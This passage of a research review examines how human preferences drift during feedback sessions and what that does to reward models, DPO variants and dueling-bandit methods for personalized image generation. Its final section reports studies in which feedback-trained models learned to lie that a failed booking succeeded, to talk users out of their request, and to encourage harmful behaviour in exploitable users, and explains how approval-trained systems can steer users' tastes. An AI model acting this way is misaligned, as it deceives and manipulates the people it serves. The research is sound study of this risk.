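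All the annotators of a batch saw its tweets in the same order. Shuffling the tweets separately for each person would have kept any one tweet from always coming last, but people would still have used the labels less as they went on. Averaged over all positions, the rates of label use would be about 1.4 and 2.2 points lower than at the start. Similarly, if looking at many generated portraits gradually makes everyone prefer less polished ones, shuffling the portraits spreads the change across the dataset without removing it.

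Randomizing the order also does little for a model of one person, because that person sees the images in only one order. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), each annotator scored the texts in a different random order. One annotator reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. The paper suggests that the different orders may partly explain why the annotators' scores differed. Averaging across annotators can reduce this effect, but a system that learns one person's taste has only that person's answers.

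Some systems cannot randomize the order. Beck and colleagues point out that in active learning, a program chooses which items people label next based on which labels would most help train the model. Preferential Bayesian optimization similarly chooses each pair based on the answers so far. People who make similar early choices may then see similar images, and their preferences may shift in similar ways. None of these studies measured order effects in choices between generated images, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

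### Swapped choices that annotators did not notice

Reversed answers can badly damage a reward model with little effect on the usual measure of its quality. Wu (2026) showed this in *Aligning to Illusions*, using choices between chatbot replies. Wu first tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choices, adapting earlier work on choice blindness from faces to text.

Fifty people each chose the better reply in 20 pairs of AI-written replies. For half of their choices, they then had to explain the decision on a page that showed only one reply. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four swaps.

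Their explanations suggest that many had not changed their minds. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation matched the reply the person had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. In 42 cases, it matched the swapped reply, so the person was defending a choice they had not made. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match either reply, and participants reported the swap in the remaining 18 cases. Wu used language models to sort the explanations, then checked the results by hand.

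Replacing people with language models would not necessarily make the answers more stable. Wu also asked fifteen models to choose a reply and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases. But when the models' first answers gave the choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen, for example from 1.5% to 51.7% for DeepSeek-R1. When Wu instead argued that the other reply was much better, models usually agreed, with a median rate of 91.4% among the thirteen models tested correctly.

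The experiment on reward models used 160,800 existing human choices between chatbot replies, not the participants' answers. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected replies in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of those choices. He then trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion), on each version of the data.

Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by how much higher each model scored the preferred reply than the rejected one, averaged over 8,552 test pairs. He estimated that swapping 16.3% of the training choices halved this difference for DeBERTa, and that swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. These swaps added to any errors already in the data. Participants in the first experiment agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

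Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which a model gave the preferred reply the higher score, fell much less. It dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the choices swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The only sharp fall was at 50%, where accuracy dropped by 17.4 points, to about the level of guessing.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the two measures differ. Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B 80% of the time, which gives a score gap of 1.386. If someone swaps 30% of the choices at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, and the gap shrinks by almost two thirds, to 0.49. A still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair does not change. If 50% of the choices are swapped, A and B win equally often and the gap falls to zero.

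When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score, both models lost nearly all of their signal, but swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Wu attributes this to how strongly close pairs influence what a reward model learns. People also contradict themselves most often on close pairs, so real errors may do more harm than the same number of randomly placed ones.

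Wu then tested whether weaker signals led to worse choices of replies. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the reply it scored highest from sets of up to 64, a method called best-of-N selection. Wu judged the selected replies with a reward model trained on the unswapped choices. Selection improved the replies by 0.335 points on that model's scale when none of the selecting model's training choices were swapped, and by about zero when half were.

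The damaged models' own scores kept rising as the number of replies grew. This happens with any scoring rule, since the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer who looked only at the models' own scores would think that selection was working. However, Wu's judge was also a reward model, so the experiment does not show how much worse people would have found the replies.

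Wu swapped labels at random, which differs from preference drift. Someone whose preference drifts gives an accurate answer each time, and their answers change in a pattern over time. Wu notes that the experiments do not address how preferences change over a longer period.

The comparison is still useful because an old answer can act like a swapped label when a method uses it to estimate a current preference. The avatar designer now picks men 20% of the time, but two thirds of her answers come from when she had the opposite preference. Treating those answers as swapped gives 0.2 × ⅓ + 0.8 × ⅔ = 60%, which matches the pooled estimate. A swap rate of two thirds is higher than any Wu tested. Once more than half the labels are effectively swapped, the signal reverses rather than just weakening.

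Accuracy could hide this error too. If a developer tests the pooled model on choices from the whole session, its prediction that the designer prefers men is right 60% of the time, but on her last ten choices it is right only 20% of the time. Small changes in preference would also reverse the favourite in close pairs first. If a face loses 0.5 points of utility, a lead of 0.3 becomes a deficit of 0.2, while a lead of 1.386 shrinks to 0.886 and the face remains the favourite.

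### A stable scorer and a stable person

Image generators personalized to one user avoid averaging different people's tastes, but they may still average that user's tastes over time. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) had around 200 people give about 70,000 ratings to 5,077 generated images, and trained a single scorer on those ratings. For each person in the training data, the scorer learns a fixed list of numbers that represents their taste and combines it with details such as age and gender.

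The scorer can then steer an image generator. A language model writes 20 variations of a prompt, the generator turns each one into an image, and the scorer picks the image it predicts the user will like most. The language model starts the next round from that image's prompt, and the process runs for up to five rounds.

Maerten and colleagues ran this process twice for each user to check that the results were not arbitrary. They kept the generator's random starting point the same, so only the language model's suggestions differed. The two runs led to similar images, and the researchers describe the scorer as a "stable compass" for individual taste. One user started with a prompt about concrete walls and house plants, and both final prompts included a "weathered concrete wall" and a "mystical forest". Another user's runs both produced low camera angles and vivid colours, and a third's both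 tended towards warm, golden light.

This test shows that the scorer is stable, but it gives little evidence about whether the user's preferences are. Users judged no images during the two runs, and both runs searched for the highest score using the same scorer and the same numbers for each user. If a user had stopped liking golden light the day after rating the images, the runs would still have produced golden light. To test whether a user's preferences are stable, researchers could collect new ratings some weeks later, train separate scorers on the old and new ratings, and compare the images each one leads to.

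A separate study, in which people compared the finished images, provides better evidence that their tastes lasted. Six people from the original data chose between images generated from the original prompt and images optimized for them, for the other participants, or with general-purpose reward models. The researchers ranked the images on the Elo scale with a Bradley-Terry model.

| Images | Score |
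|---|---|
| Optimized for the person judging | 1065 |
| Optimized for other participants | 1038 |
| Original prompt | 1016 |
| Optimized with the reward model HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimized with the reward model Q-Align | 922 |

On the usual Elo scale, these scores mean that people would prefer an image optimized for them over one optimized for someone else about 54% of the time, and over the original image about 57% of the time. Their earlier ratings therefore still helped predict what they liked. But much of the improvement came from changes that also appealed to other people, and the small advantage of personal images does not rule out some drift in each person's taste.

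### When a fixed preference is a reasonable assumption

Some users do have a fixed aim. Rajagopalan and colleagues describe a person who wants a picture of the street where she grew up. After each round, their system combines all the choices so far, without giving recent ones extra weight. This makes sense for someone trying to reproduce a memory, because the first choice is as informative about the target as the last. In their tests, the system came closer to the target than five alternatives did.

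The order of images may also matter little in short sessions, at least when a task has a right answer. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) asked 713 people to check whether a box on a blurred photograph surrounded a face, and to move the box if it did not. Participants believed an AI system had placed the boxes. In the first experiment, some people saw most of the wrong boxes early in a 40-image session, some saw most of them late, and others saw them spread evenly.

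The three groups were about equally accurate, with boxes that overlapped the face by 75% to 76% on average. Those who saw more errors early were slightly less likely to go along with a wrong box on a difficult image. Their boxes overlapped the wrong one by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups. In a second experiment, the system's accuracy in one session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with it in the next. These results suggest that a short session need not distort people's answers much. But the position of a face does not depend on taste, so the results do not show that a person's idea of an attractive avatar would be equally stable.

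Drift is also less likely to change a person's choice when the difference between two images is clear. If a change lowers the gap between two faces from 3 to 2.5, the chance of choosing the better one falls only from 95% to 92%. Maerten and colleagues' scorer correctly predicted which image new users had rated higher for 66% of pairs. Accuracy rose to nearly 80% when they left out pairs with similar ratings. One fixed description of each person therefore predicted clear preferences fairly well, but this test leaves out the close pairs that a small change would be most likely to reverse.

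Pooling can also make up for having little data on any one person. Maerten and colleagues trained their scorer on ratings of artworks and photographs as well as generated images. It needs only about 15 ratings from a new user to find people with similar tastes, and it then represents her by combining the numbers it uses to represent them. This would be difficult if every rating quickly went out of date.

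Methods that allow for changing preferences can perform worse when preferences stay fixed. In the PRISM simulation without reversed ratings, the updated model that always picked the top-scoring reply averaged 0.684, while the method that Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy designed to detect changes averaged 0.681. The difference was not statistically significant, but a simpler method that relied only on recent answers could lose more.

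Suppose the avatar designer never changes her mind and has an 80% chance of picking the man in each comparison. In a run of ten comparisons, she will pick him six times or fewer about 12% of the time by chance, but twice or fewer only about once in 13,000 runs. If she picked him 16 times in the first 20 comparisons and six times in the last ten, the last ten alone would give an estimate of 60%, while all 30 would give 73%, which is much closer to the true 80%.

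## Methods that discount or discard old choices

Nakashima and colleagues have not tested their proposal to give recent rewards more weight in the avatar system, and they do not say how quickly the weights of older rewards should fall. A common method is to multiply the weight of each earlier choice by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, every time the person makes a new choice. With a discount factor of 0.8, the latest choice has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, and the one before that 0.64.

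Suppose the system varies age 15 times. The new face wins eight of the first ten trials and then, because the user's preference has changed, loses the next five. The plain average is 8/15, or 0.53, so age still looks worth varying. The discounted average divides the weighted wins by the total weight. If the eight wins were spread evenly over the first ten trials, the result is 1.17/4.82, or about 0.24.

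Discounting would shorten the delays in the avatar system. In the earlier example, the bandit rule kept varying age for nine more faces when the user stopped caring about it after 20 rounds, and for 23 more when she stopped after 40. If the system discounted the averages by 0.8 per trial and left the bonus unchanged, the delays would be three and four faces, respectively.

Discounting bases the estimate on so few choices that chance has a large effect. With a discount factor of 0.8, the weights of all past choices add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so even a long history counts for no more than five new choices. A direction with a true win rate of 80% has a 4% chance of losing any two given consecutive trials. Those two losses would lower a discounted average from 0.80 to 0.51, but would lower a plain average over 15 earlier trials only from 0.80 to 0.71.

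The effect of discounting also depends on how the system measures a reward's age. With 16 directions and 50 rounds, it varies each direction about three times on average. If it counts only trials of the same direction, there are few old rewards to discount. If it counts every round, a reward from 16 rounds ago has a weight of 0.03, so a direction's earlier rewards barely count by the time the system varies it again. Discounting the bandit's rewards would also not change the separate optimizer for each direction, where an early preference for older men would still count in full.

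### Discounted DPO

Son and colleagues apply a discount factor to DPO, for training language models on choices that people made over a long period. They call the method non-stationary DPO, "non-stationary" being the statistical term for something that changes over time. It starts from a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which the utility of each option can depend on the time t:

P(A over B at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A, t) − u(B, t))))

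Estimating a separate set of utilities for every moment would leave very few choices for each. Son and colleagues therefore estimate only the current utilities, at time T, and treat older choices as weaker evidence about them. The loss for a choice made at time t is the DPO loss multiplied by a weight:

Loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ( β log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β log(p(l)/p₀(l)) )

Here γ is the discount factor, and the other symbols mean the same as in ordinary DPO. Choices from the step just before the present have a weight of 1. As γ approaches 1, all the weights do too, and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

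A discount factor γ is easier to judge by its half-life, log(0.5)/log(γ), which is the number of steps after which a choice counts half as much.

| Discount factor | Half-life in steps | Greatest total weight, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 |
| 0.97 | 22.8 | 33 |

A time step can contain many choices. In one of the experiments, 10,000 choices spanned 100 time steps, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the whole dataset had the weight of about 2,000 undiscounted choices. If the same factor were applied at every choice in an avatar session, the whole session would have the weight of at most 20.

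The weights improve the estimate for the designer who picked the man in 16 of 20 comparisons and then in only 2 of 10. A fixed-preference model estimated that she would pick the man 60% of the time, but the true rate had fallen to 20%. If her answers were spread evenly within each period, a discount factor of 0.9 per choice lowers the estimate to 39%, and a factor of 0.8 lowers it to 26%. Both discounted estimates show that she now prefers women, but they understate how strongly.

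### How much error remains

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one for current preferences. Their proof splits the error in the estimated preferences into two parts. The learning error comes from having few and noisy choices, and it grows when the method forgets more. The tracking error comes from old choices that describe old preferences, and it grows when the method forgets less. They balance the two with

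γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where T is the number of time steps and d is the number of features that determine utility. B is the variation budget, an upper limit on the total distance that preferences move over the period.

With that setting, the shortfall in expected reward is at most on the order of d · √B · n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is the amount of drift and n is the number of choices. Quadrupling the drift therefore doubles this bound. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many choices, compared with four times as many under the usual results for fixed preferences.

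The variation budget adds up all movement in preferences, so one large jump counts as much as many small steps covering the same distance, and a change that is later reversed counts twice. The proof also assumes that the developer knows B, has choices from every time step, and trains a much simpler kind of model than a modern generator. In practice, a developer would have to guess the discount factor or test several on recent choices.

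### Experiments with simulated drift

In the simplest experiment, Son and colleagues simulated 20 choices in each of 100 steps. The simulated preferences stayed fixed for the first 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. The discount factor for a change of this size should be about 0.94 according to the formula above, but the method predicted over 80% of current preferences correctly with any factor from 0.5 to 0.97. As the factor got closer to 1, the method behaved more like ordinary DPO, which did worse.

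A sliding window, which gives full weight to recent choices and none to older ones, worked best at about 33 steps, the period since the change had finished. A ten-step window reached a similar accuracy but needed more training, and windows longer than 33 steps did worse because they included outdated choices. The discounted version was less sensitive to its setting.

The other experiments used the language model Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Son and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of new pairs in which the trained model gave the higher implied score to the currently preferred text.

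| What supplied the choices | How they changed | Discounted DPO compared with ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers from two countries | Gradually, from the United States to Germany, Japan or Brazil | Over 60% accuracy, against about 55% |
| Two reward models | Suddenly, at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100 | Up to about 20 percentage points better |
| A helpfulness score and a safety score | Gradually | Over 10 percentage points better |

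Discounting helped most when the change came late and affected most of the pairs, because few choices then reflected the new preferences. It had little effect when the two reward models ranked 70% of pairs or fewer differently, and it did no harm when preferences stayed the same. Adding the time step to the model's prompt so that it could learn the change did not help noticeably.

In the experiments with helpfulness and safety scores, the researchers calculated the discount factor from the step at which the sudden change occurred. If their formula uses the natural logarithm, a change at step 51 gives 0.91 and a change at step 81 gives 0.76. A developer with real data would not know when the change occurred, so the method may perform worse in use than it did in these experiments. The printed formula for the gradual change also reverses its two weights, probably by mistake, since the text describes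 a steady move from helpfulness to safety.

The drift in these experiments came from replacing one scoring model with another, or one country's opinions with another's, rather than from anyone changing their mind, and all of it concerned text. The results show that discounting can recover a new preference when the choices switch from one consistent source to another, but they don't show that one person's choices between images change in that way.

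*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies a similar idea on a shorter timescale, using a version of DPO for conversations whose context changes as they go on. It weights the loss by how relevant each turn is in time and varies how closely the new model must stay to the original. An avatar session is closer in length to a conversation than to a dataset collected over months, but this method too works on text.

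### Choosing from a recent window of images

*PrefGen*, the image generator that takes a user's past preferences as input, needs no retraining when those preferences change. Replacing old examples with recent ones works like a sliding window. This assumes that a long history consists of shorter periods in which taste is fairly stable. The landscape demonstration covered one user and included no measurements.

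In training, the generator received between 6 and 14 labelled images per user. That is enough when tastes are simple and consistent, as they were in most of its training data, which came from about 50,000 simulated users instructed to treat their preferences as "stable and consistent". A companion model that predicts which of two images a user would like was right 98.7% of the time for such simulated users. For real people from the Pick-a-Pic data, it was right only 53.1% of the time, and human experts who saw the same examples were right 57.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

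A short window may therefore contain too little information about a real person, even if every choice in it is up to date. One remedy is to learn more from each choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers a person's current reward function from a few recent comparisons. The paper shows mathematically that response times add information about how strong a preference is, which choices alone lack, and that this lets the model adapt correctly to preferences that are new to it. Nakashima and colleagues likewise suggest recording how long users look at a face before they swipe, though mainly to reduce the number of comparisons.

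### Searching while the best option changes

Mathematicians have studied sudden shifts in preference most closely in a problem called dueling bandits. In each round, a system shows a person two of K options and learns only which one she prefers. The probability that she prefers one option to another can change from round to round.

The benchmark is usually the Condorcet winner, the option that would beat each of the others more than half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the option with the highest utility. Dynamic regret measures how much worse the system does than if it had always shown the current winner. The regret for one round is the current winner's average chance of beating the two options shown, minus one half, so it is at most 0.5. If the winner would beat both options 80% of the time, the regret for that round is 0.3.

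Dynamic regret can differ from regret against a fixed face when preferences reverse. Suppose a user always prefers face A to face B for 25 rounds, then always prefers B for another 25. A system that shows only A has a total regret of zero compared with either fixed face, because its gains and losses cancel. Its dynamic regret is 25 × 0.5, or 12.5.

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) describes a method that keeps dynamic regret low without requiring advance information about how often the winner will change. It keeps a set of good options, shows random pairs from the options still in play, and drops an option once another has beaten it by a large enough margin. Because a dropped option might later become the best, the method temporarily brings dropped options back at random times. When no good options remain, it treats this as a sign that preferences have changed and restarts with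 every option.

They prove that its dynamic regret over T rounds is at most

c · log³(T) · K · √((S + 1)T)

where S is the number of times the winner changes and c is a constant they do not specify. Changes that leave the winner in place do not count. If the user's second and third favourite faces swap places in every round, S is still zero. Because the bound grows roughly with the square root of T, the average regret per round eventually approaches zero, as long as changes of winner remain rare.

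### Which shifts a system can track

Some changes of winner hardly matter, such as when two almost equally good faces keep alternating as the winner. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore also define significant shifts, and *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) adopts their definition. An option has significant regret over a stretch of rounds if the current winners' advantages over it add up to at least √(K × the length of the stretch), measuring the length from the first round to the last. A significant shift occurs once every option has had significant regret over some stretch since the previous significant shift, so that no single option would have been safe to show throughout.

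Suk and Agarwal show that a system can keep its regret low without knowing when these shifts happen or how many there are, if preferences always meet two conditions. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Under strong stochastic transitivity, her preference for A over C must be at least as strong as each of the other two. Under the stochastic triangle inequality, it can be no stronger than the sum of those two. When both conditions hold, their method's regret is at most a constant times log³(T) · √(K(L + 1)T), where L is the number of significant shifts.

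If the only assumption is that each round has a Condorcet winner, no method can always do this. The proof uses three options and a user whose preferences switch at random between two patterns. She always prefers option 1 to option 3 in one pattern, and 3 to 1 in the other. Option 2 is almost level with both, so it would be safe to show every time. But because the patterns alternate at random, every comparison looks like a coin toss, and the system cannot discover which option is safe. In some versions of this example, any method has a regret of at least T/8, even though no significant shift occurs.

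The Bradley-Terry model meets both conditions, so the favourable result applies to a user whose choices always follow that model, even if her utilities change. The result may not apply to constructed preferences, because someone who notices glasses in one comparison and age in the next might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which breaks the first condition.

A later paper, *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024), partly fills the gap between the two cases. Its result requires only that the best option beats each rival by at least as much as any other option would. The remaining options need not have a consistent order. A system can then track some of the larger changes, but the bound grows with T^(2/3), faster than the square root of T. The paper also covers the Borda winner, the option most likely to beat one picked at random.

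### What the bounds mean for 50 comparisons

These guarantees give almost no information about an avatar session. In the easiest possible case, with two faces, one change of winner and 50 comparisons, the cube of log(50) is about 60. If c is 1, the ANACONDA bound is then about 60 × 2 × √100, or 1,200, but the greatest possible regret in 50 rounds is 25. With the same assumptions, the bound would fall below the greatest possible regret only after about 3.7 billion comparisons.

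Leaving out the logarithms doesn't help much, because the rest of the formula gives 20 for two faces and 30 for three, and the maximum is 25.

A method with a weak bound can still perform well, because the bound covers the worst case. But this method's rule for dropping options depends on the same quantities as the bound. With two faces and the rule's constant set to 1, the evidence against a face would have to reach about 55 over the whole session for the method to drop it, while a face that lost every comparison would accumulate only about 25 on average. The method would therefore rarely drop anything and would keep showing random pairs to the end.

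A shift also needs a long session to count as significant. If there are two faces and the user prefers the current winner 80% of the time, the other face needs 22 rounds to reach significant regret, so a significant shift takes about 22 rounds before the change and 22 after it. With ten faces that each lose to the winner 80% of the time, it takes 111 rounds for one of them to reach significant regret, so a designer who completely changed her mind halfway through a 50-round session would not have made a significant shift.

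### Discarding old answers after a detected change

In *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024) tested methods for much shorter interactions on simulated decision-makers. Their system searches for designs that do well on several numerical objectives, such as cost and speed. There were 4, 10 or 20 possible objectives, but the simulated decision-maker cared about only two at the start. In each of nine interactions, the decision-maker ranked five designs, which gives the order of ten pairs.

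Her preferences changed once, at the third interaction. The researchers varied the size of the change from 0, meaning no change, to 1, where the objectives that had mattered swapped roles with those that had not. The system received no information about the timing or size of the change.

To detect a change, the system works out from the latest ranking which objectives seem to matter. If any of them is missing from the set it is currently optimizing, it concludes that the person's preferences have changed. It then updates the set and applies one of three rules to the earlier rankings:

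- "None" keeps every ranking.
- "Fixed" uses only the latest ranking, whether or not anything has changed.
- "Dynamic" keeps every ranking until the system detects a change, then discards all but the latest.

The dynamic rule gave the best final designs, and its advantage was clearest when the change was large. The fixed rule always did worst, even after a complete change, probably because ten pairs are too few to learn from. With no change, the "none" rule seems to have done better than the dynamic rule during the interactions, and its lead narrowed as the change grew. False alarms could explain this lead, since a system that has to pick out two relevant objectives among 20 from five designs will sometimes be wrong and discard good data.

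Shavarani and colleagues give few numbers for this comparison. Averaged over all their settings, detection raised the utility of the final design from 0.87 to between 0.88 and 0.89. That gain also includes the benefit of optimizing the right objectives, so it does not isolate the effect of discarding old rankings.

This kind of method would detect a change if an avatar designer began to care about smiles, a feature the system had been ignoring. It would miss a switch from preferring older faces to preferring younger ones, because age matters in both cases. It would also miss a loss of interest in glasses, because the features that still matter are already in the set. A system for images would therefore need to check whether the direction of a preference had changed, as well as which features mattered.

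A simpler detector could count surprising answers. Suppose the designer chooses men 80% of the time, and the system resets whenever she picks the woman in at least four of the last five comparisons. Any five comparisons then have a 0.7% chance of triggering a reset if her preference is unchanged and a 74% chance if it has reversed. If she chooses men only 60% of the time, the chances are 9% and 34%, so the detector would often reset when nothing had changed and would still miss most reversals in the first five answers after they occur.

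### Discounting and resetting in three cases

How well the two approaches work depends on how preferences change. The table covers three designers who have each made 40 comparisons between a man and a woman, and gives the true chance that each designer will pick the man next and the average estimate of that chance under each method. The discount factor is 0.9 per choice.

| What happened | True chance | All choices count equally | Discounting | Resetting |
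|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift from 80% to 20% over the session | 20% | 50% | 33% | 35% if it resets halfway |
| A lasting shift from 80% to 20% after 30 choices | 20% | 65% | 40% | 20% if it resets at the shift |
| A shift from 80% to 20% after 20 choices, and a return to 80% after 30 | 80% | 65% | 66% | 80% if it resets both times, 50% if it misses the return |

Discounting suits slow drift because it does not depend on the preference changing at a particular moment. Its estimate lags by about eight choices, but this lag stays roughly constant as the drift continues. A reset rule may never detect slow drift, since each answer differs only slightly from the system's prediction, and its estimate would then be no better than 50%.

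After a lasting shift, resetting does best if the system detects the shift in time. Its estimate is right on average but uses only ten answers, so its standard error is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a plain average of 40 answers from someone whose preference never changed. Discounting is a compromise between resetting and plain averaging. It doesn't require detecting the shift, but ten choices after the shift, the choices made before it still carry a third of the total weight.

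The designer who returns to her original preference is the hardest to serve. Discounting old choices gains almost nothing in her case, and a reset that fails to detect her return does worse than a method that gives every choice equal weight. If the change lasts only five choices, discounting or discarding old choices does harm. Suppose she picks men 80% of the time for 30 choices, picks women 80% of the time for the next five, and then goes back to her original preference. At that moment, a plain average puts her preference for men at 71%, discounting puts it at 55%, and keeping only the last five choices puts it at 20%. The avatar participant who became more interested in women and then went back to men might have found a more responsive system more frustrating.

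Setting old answers aside would be safer than deleting them. Shavarani and colleagues describe an earlier optimization method that keeps an archive of past solutions and, when preferences change, brings back those that fit the new preferences. They also suggest that their own dynamic rule could keep earlier rankings that agree with the new ones. If an avatar designer starts choosing men again, the system could compare her latest answers with those from each earlier period and reuse the answers from the period that matches.

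Neither approach decides what to show next. If the system never shows a woman, forgetting old choices only makes its predictions about images of women less certain. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested a method that also explores more when its predictions fail, using simulated changes in ratings of chatbot replies. For 75% of users, preferences changed rapidly over the first three of ten rounds of data and then settled. By the end, the method was 3.6 points ahead of one that always picked the reply with the highest predicted score, because what it had learned while preferences were changing stayed useful afterwards. The researchers did not test preferences that never stop changing, which they consider unrealistic.

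### Change that depends on the images a person sees

These methods all tie preference change to the passage of time or detect it from disagreement between old and new answers. None of them accounts for which image the person had just seen. Dynamic regret takes the sequence of preferences as given, as if the user's preferences would have changed in the same way whatever faces the system had shown her.

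Suppose two designers have made the same 20 choices. One then sees a young woman unlike any earlier face, and the other sees another older man. Until they choose again, a discounting system will have the same estimate for both, and a reset rule will not have been triggered for either. But if a very different image can suddenly shift preferences, the first designer's old choices may already be less reliable than the second's.

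An exposure-dependent model would let each image change the utility of others. In a simple version, the utility of image x at time t would be

u(x, t) = u₀(x) + Σ γ^(age of e) · w(x, e)

where u₀(x) is the utility before the session and the sum covers every image e that the person has seen. The function w(x, e) describes how much seeing e raises or lowers the utility of x, and γ makes the effect fade. An influence that lasts would need a γ of 1, while the brief effects that psychologists find between one rating and the next would need a much smaller value.

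To fit such a model, the system would have to record every image it showed, including rejected ones, along with their order and ideally how long the person viewed each one. From choices alone, it could detect only effects that differ between images, because an equal change in the appeal of every face would not affect which one the person chooses.

A larger difficulty is that a search system chooses images according to earlier answers. Someone who already prefers images of women will pick them and then be shown more of them, so her later choices will be related to what she saw even if seeing it didn't change her preferences. To separate the effect of exposure from existing preferences, a developer would need to show some images at random, as in the experiment with the young woman and the older man. The model would also need repeated comparisons between familiar images to distinguish a changed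 preference from the discovery of a better option.

Such a model could quickly become too complex to fit to one person's data. If the system describes faces by 16 directions, and seeing a face that is extreme in one direction can change the user's preference in any of the 16, there are 256 effects to estimate from at most 50 answers. A developer would have to learn most of them from other people's sessions and adjust only a few for each user, such as how strongly unusual faces affect her overall.

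## When the images a system shows change what the user wants

If a very different image can change what a person wants, a system that chooses the images partly causes the change. If developers also train that system to get users' approval, it may learn to show images that make users easier to please.

### A decision process with changing preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem for AI systems in general. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A fixed reward function scores each action, and the goal of training is to find the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

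Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has several reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state, written θ, covers anything that affects how she evaluates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the outside world and the person, with probabilities given by

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In an avatar session, s could be the images shown so far, and a could be the next image. The reward R(a, θ) is how much the designer likes that image when she is in cognitive state θ. T is the probability that seeing it changes her cognitive state to θ′.

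Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if her reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An avatar system has to show something, so a developer would need to choose what counts as doing nothing, such as showing images close to what the user asked for. Carroll and colleagues have the same problem in their clickbait example, where they count showing ordinary news as doing nothing and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

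### How approval can reward a change in preference

Suppose the avatar designer wants a stern older lawyer with a particular expression, which the generator rarely gets quite right. The generator is much better at polished portraits of young women. The table gives invented ratings out of 10 for three kinds of image, before and after her preference changes.

| Image | Original preference | Changed preference |
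|---|---|---|
| Stern older man | 6 | 2 |
| Polished older man | 4 | 5 |
| Polished young woman | 1 | 9 |

In this example, seeing any polished image changes a user's preference for the rest of the session. The system shows her five images, she rates each one as she sees it, and training favours sessions with high total ratings.

1. If the system shows five stern men, she rates each one 6, for a total of 30.
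2. If it starts with the polished older man, she rates him 4. This costs two points, but it also changes her preference.
3. The system then shows four young women, and she rates each one 9. The total is 40.

Training therefore makes the second sequence more likely. The system can change her taste just by repeating whatever led to high totals in earlier sessions, without instructions to do so or any concept of taste.

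A strong initial dislike would not necessarily prevent this. If she rated the first young woman −20 and later ones 9, ten images of young women would still total 61 points, compared with 60 for ten images of stern men. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple model with two possible preferences and no way back to the first. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing the change will always earn more total reward in a long enough session.

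Planning only one image ahead would remove the incentive here, because the stern man's 6 is the highest immediate rating. But planning only a short way ahead can influence users in other unwanted ways. In the clickbait example, a system that considers only the next click shows clickbait. Users like it at first, but it makes them lose trust in the system's recommendations. A system that plans further ahead avoids showing clickbait.

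The avatar example also relies on comparing a rating of 6 before the change with a 9 after it. Pairwise comparisons alone cannot justify that step, because they show only differences in utility between images under the same preference. A developer would need another signal, such as ratings or whether people keep the final image. The Tokyo avatar system did not learn from totals over whole sessions, so this incentive does not apply to it.

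Some experimental evidence suggests that training on approval can teach a system to steer people, though it comes from text and simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In some cases, it learned to make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea, since a user who no longer wants a ticket is easier to satisfy than one whose booking has failed.

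In another task, the model talked to simulated users about problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users and encourage that behaviour, while behaving normally with the rest. Averages over all users could easily hide this. But Williams and colleagues wrote the rules for the simulated feedback, so the experiment does not show how often real users would reward a system for steering them.

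### Which preference should count

There are at least three ways to score a session in which the designer's preference changes:

- Initial preference: add up R(a, θ) for each image, always using her cognitive state at the start.
- Preference at each moment: use her cognitive state when she sees each image.
- Final preference: use her cognitive state at the end for every image, including the first.

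Each way of scoring has a different best sequence in the avatar example.

| Images shown | Initial preference | Preference at each moment | Final preference |
|---|---|---|---|
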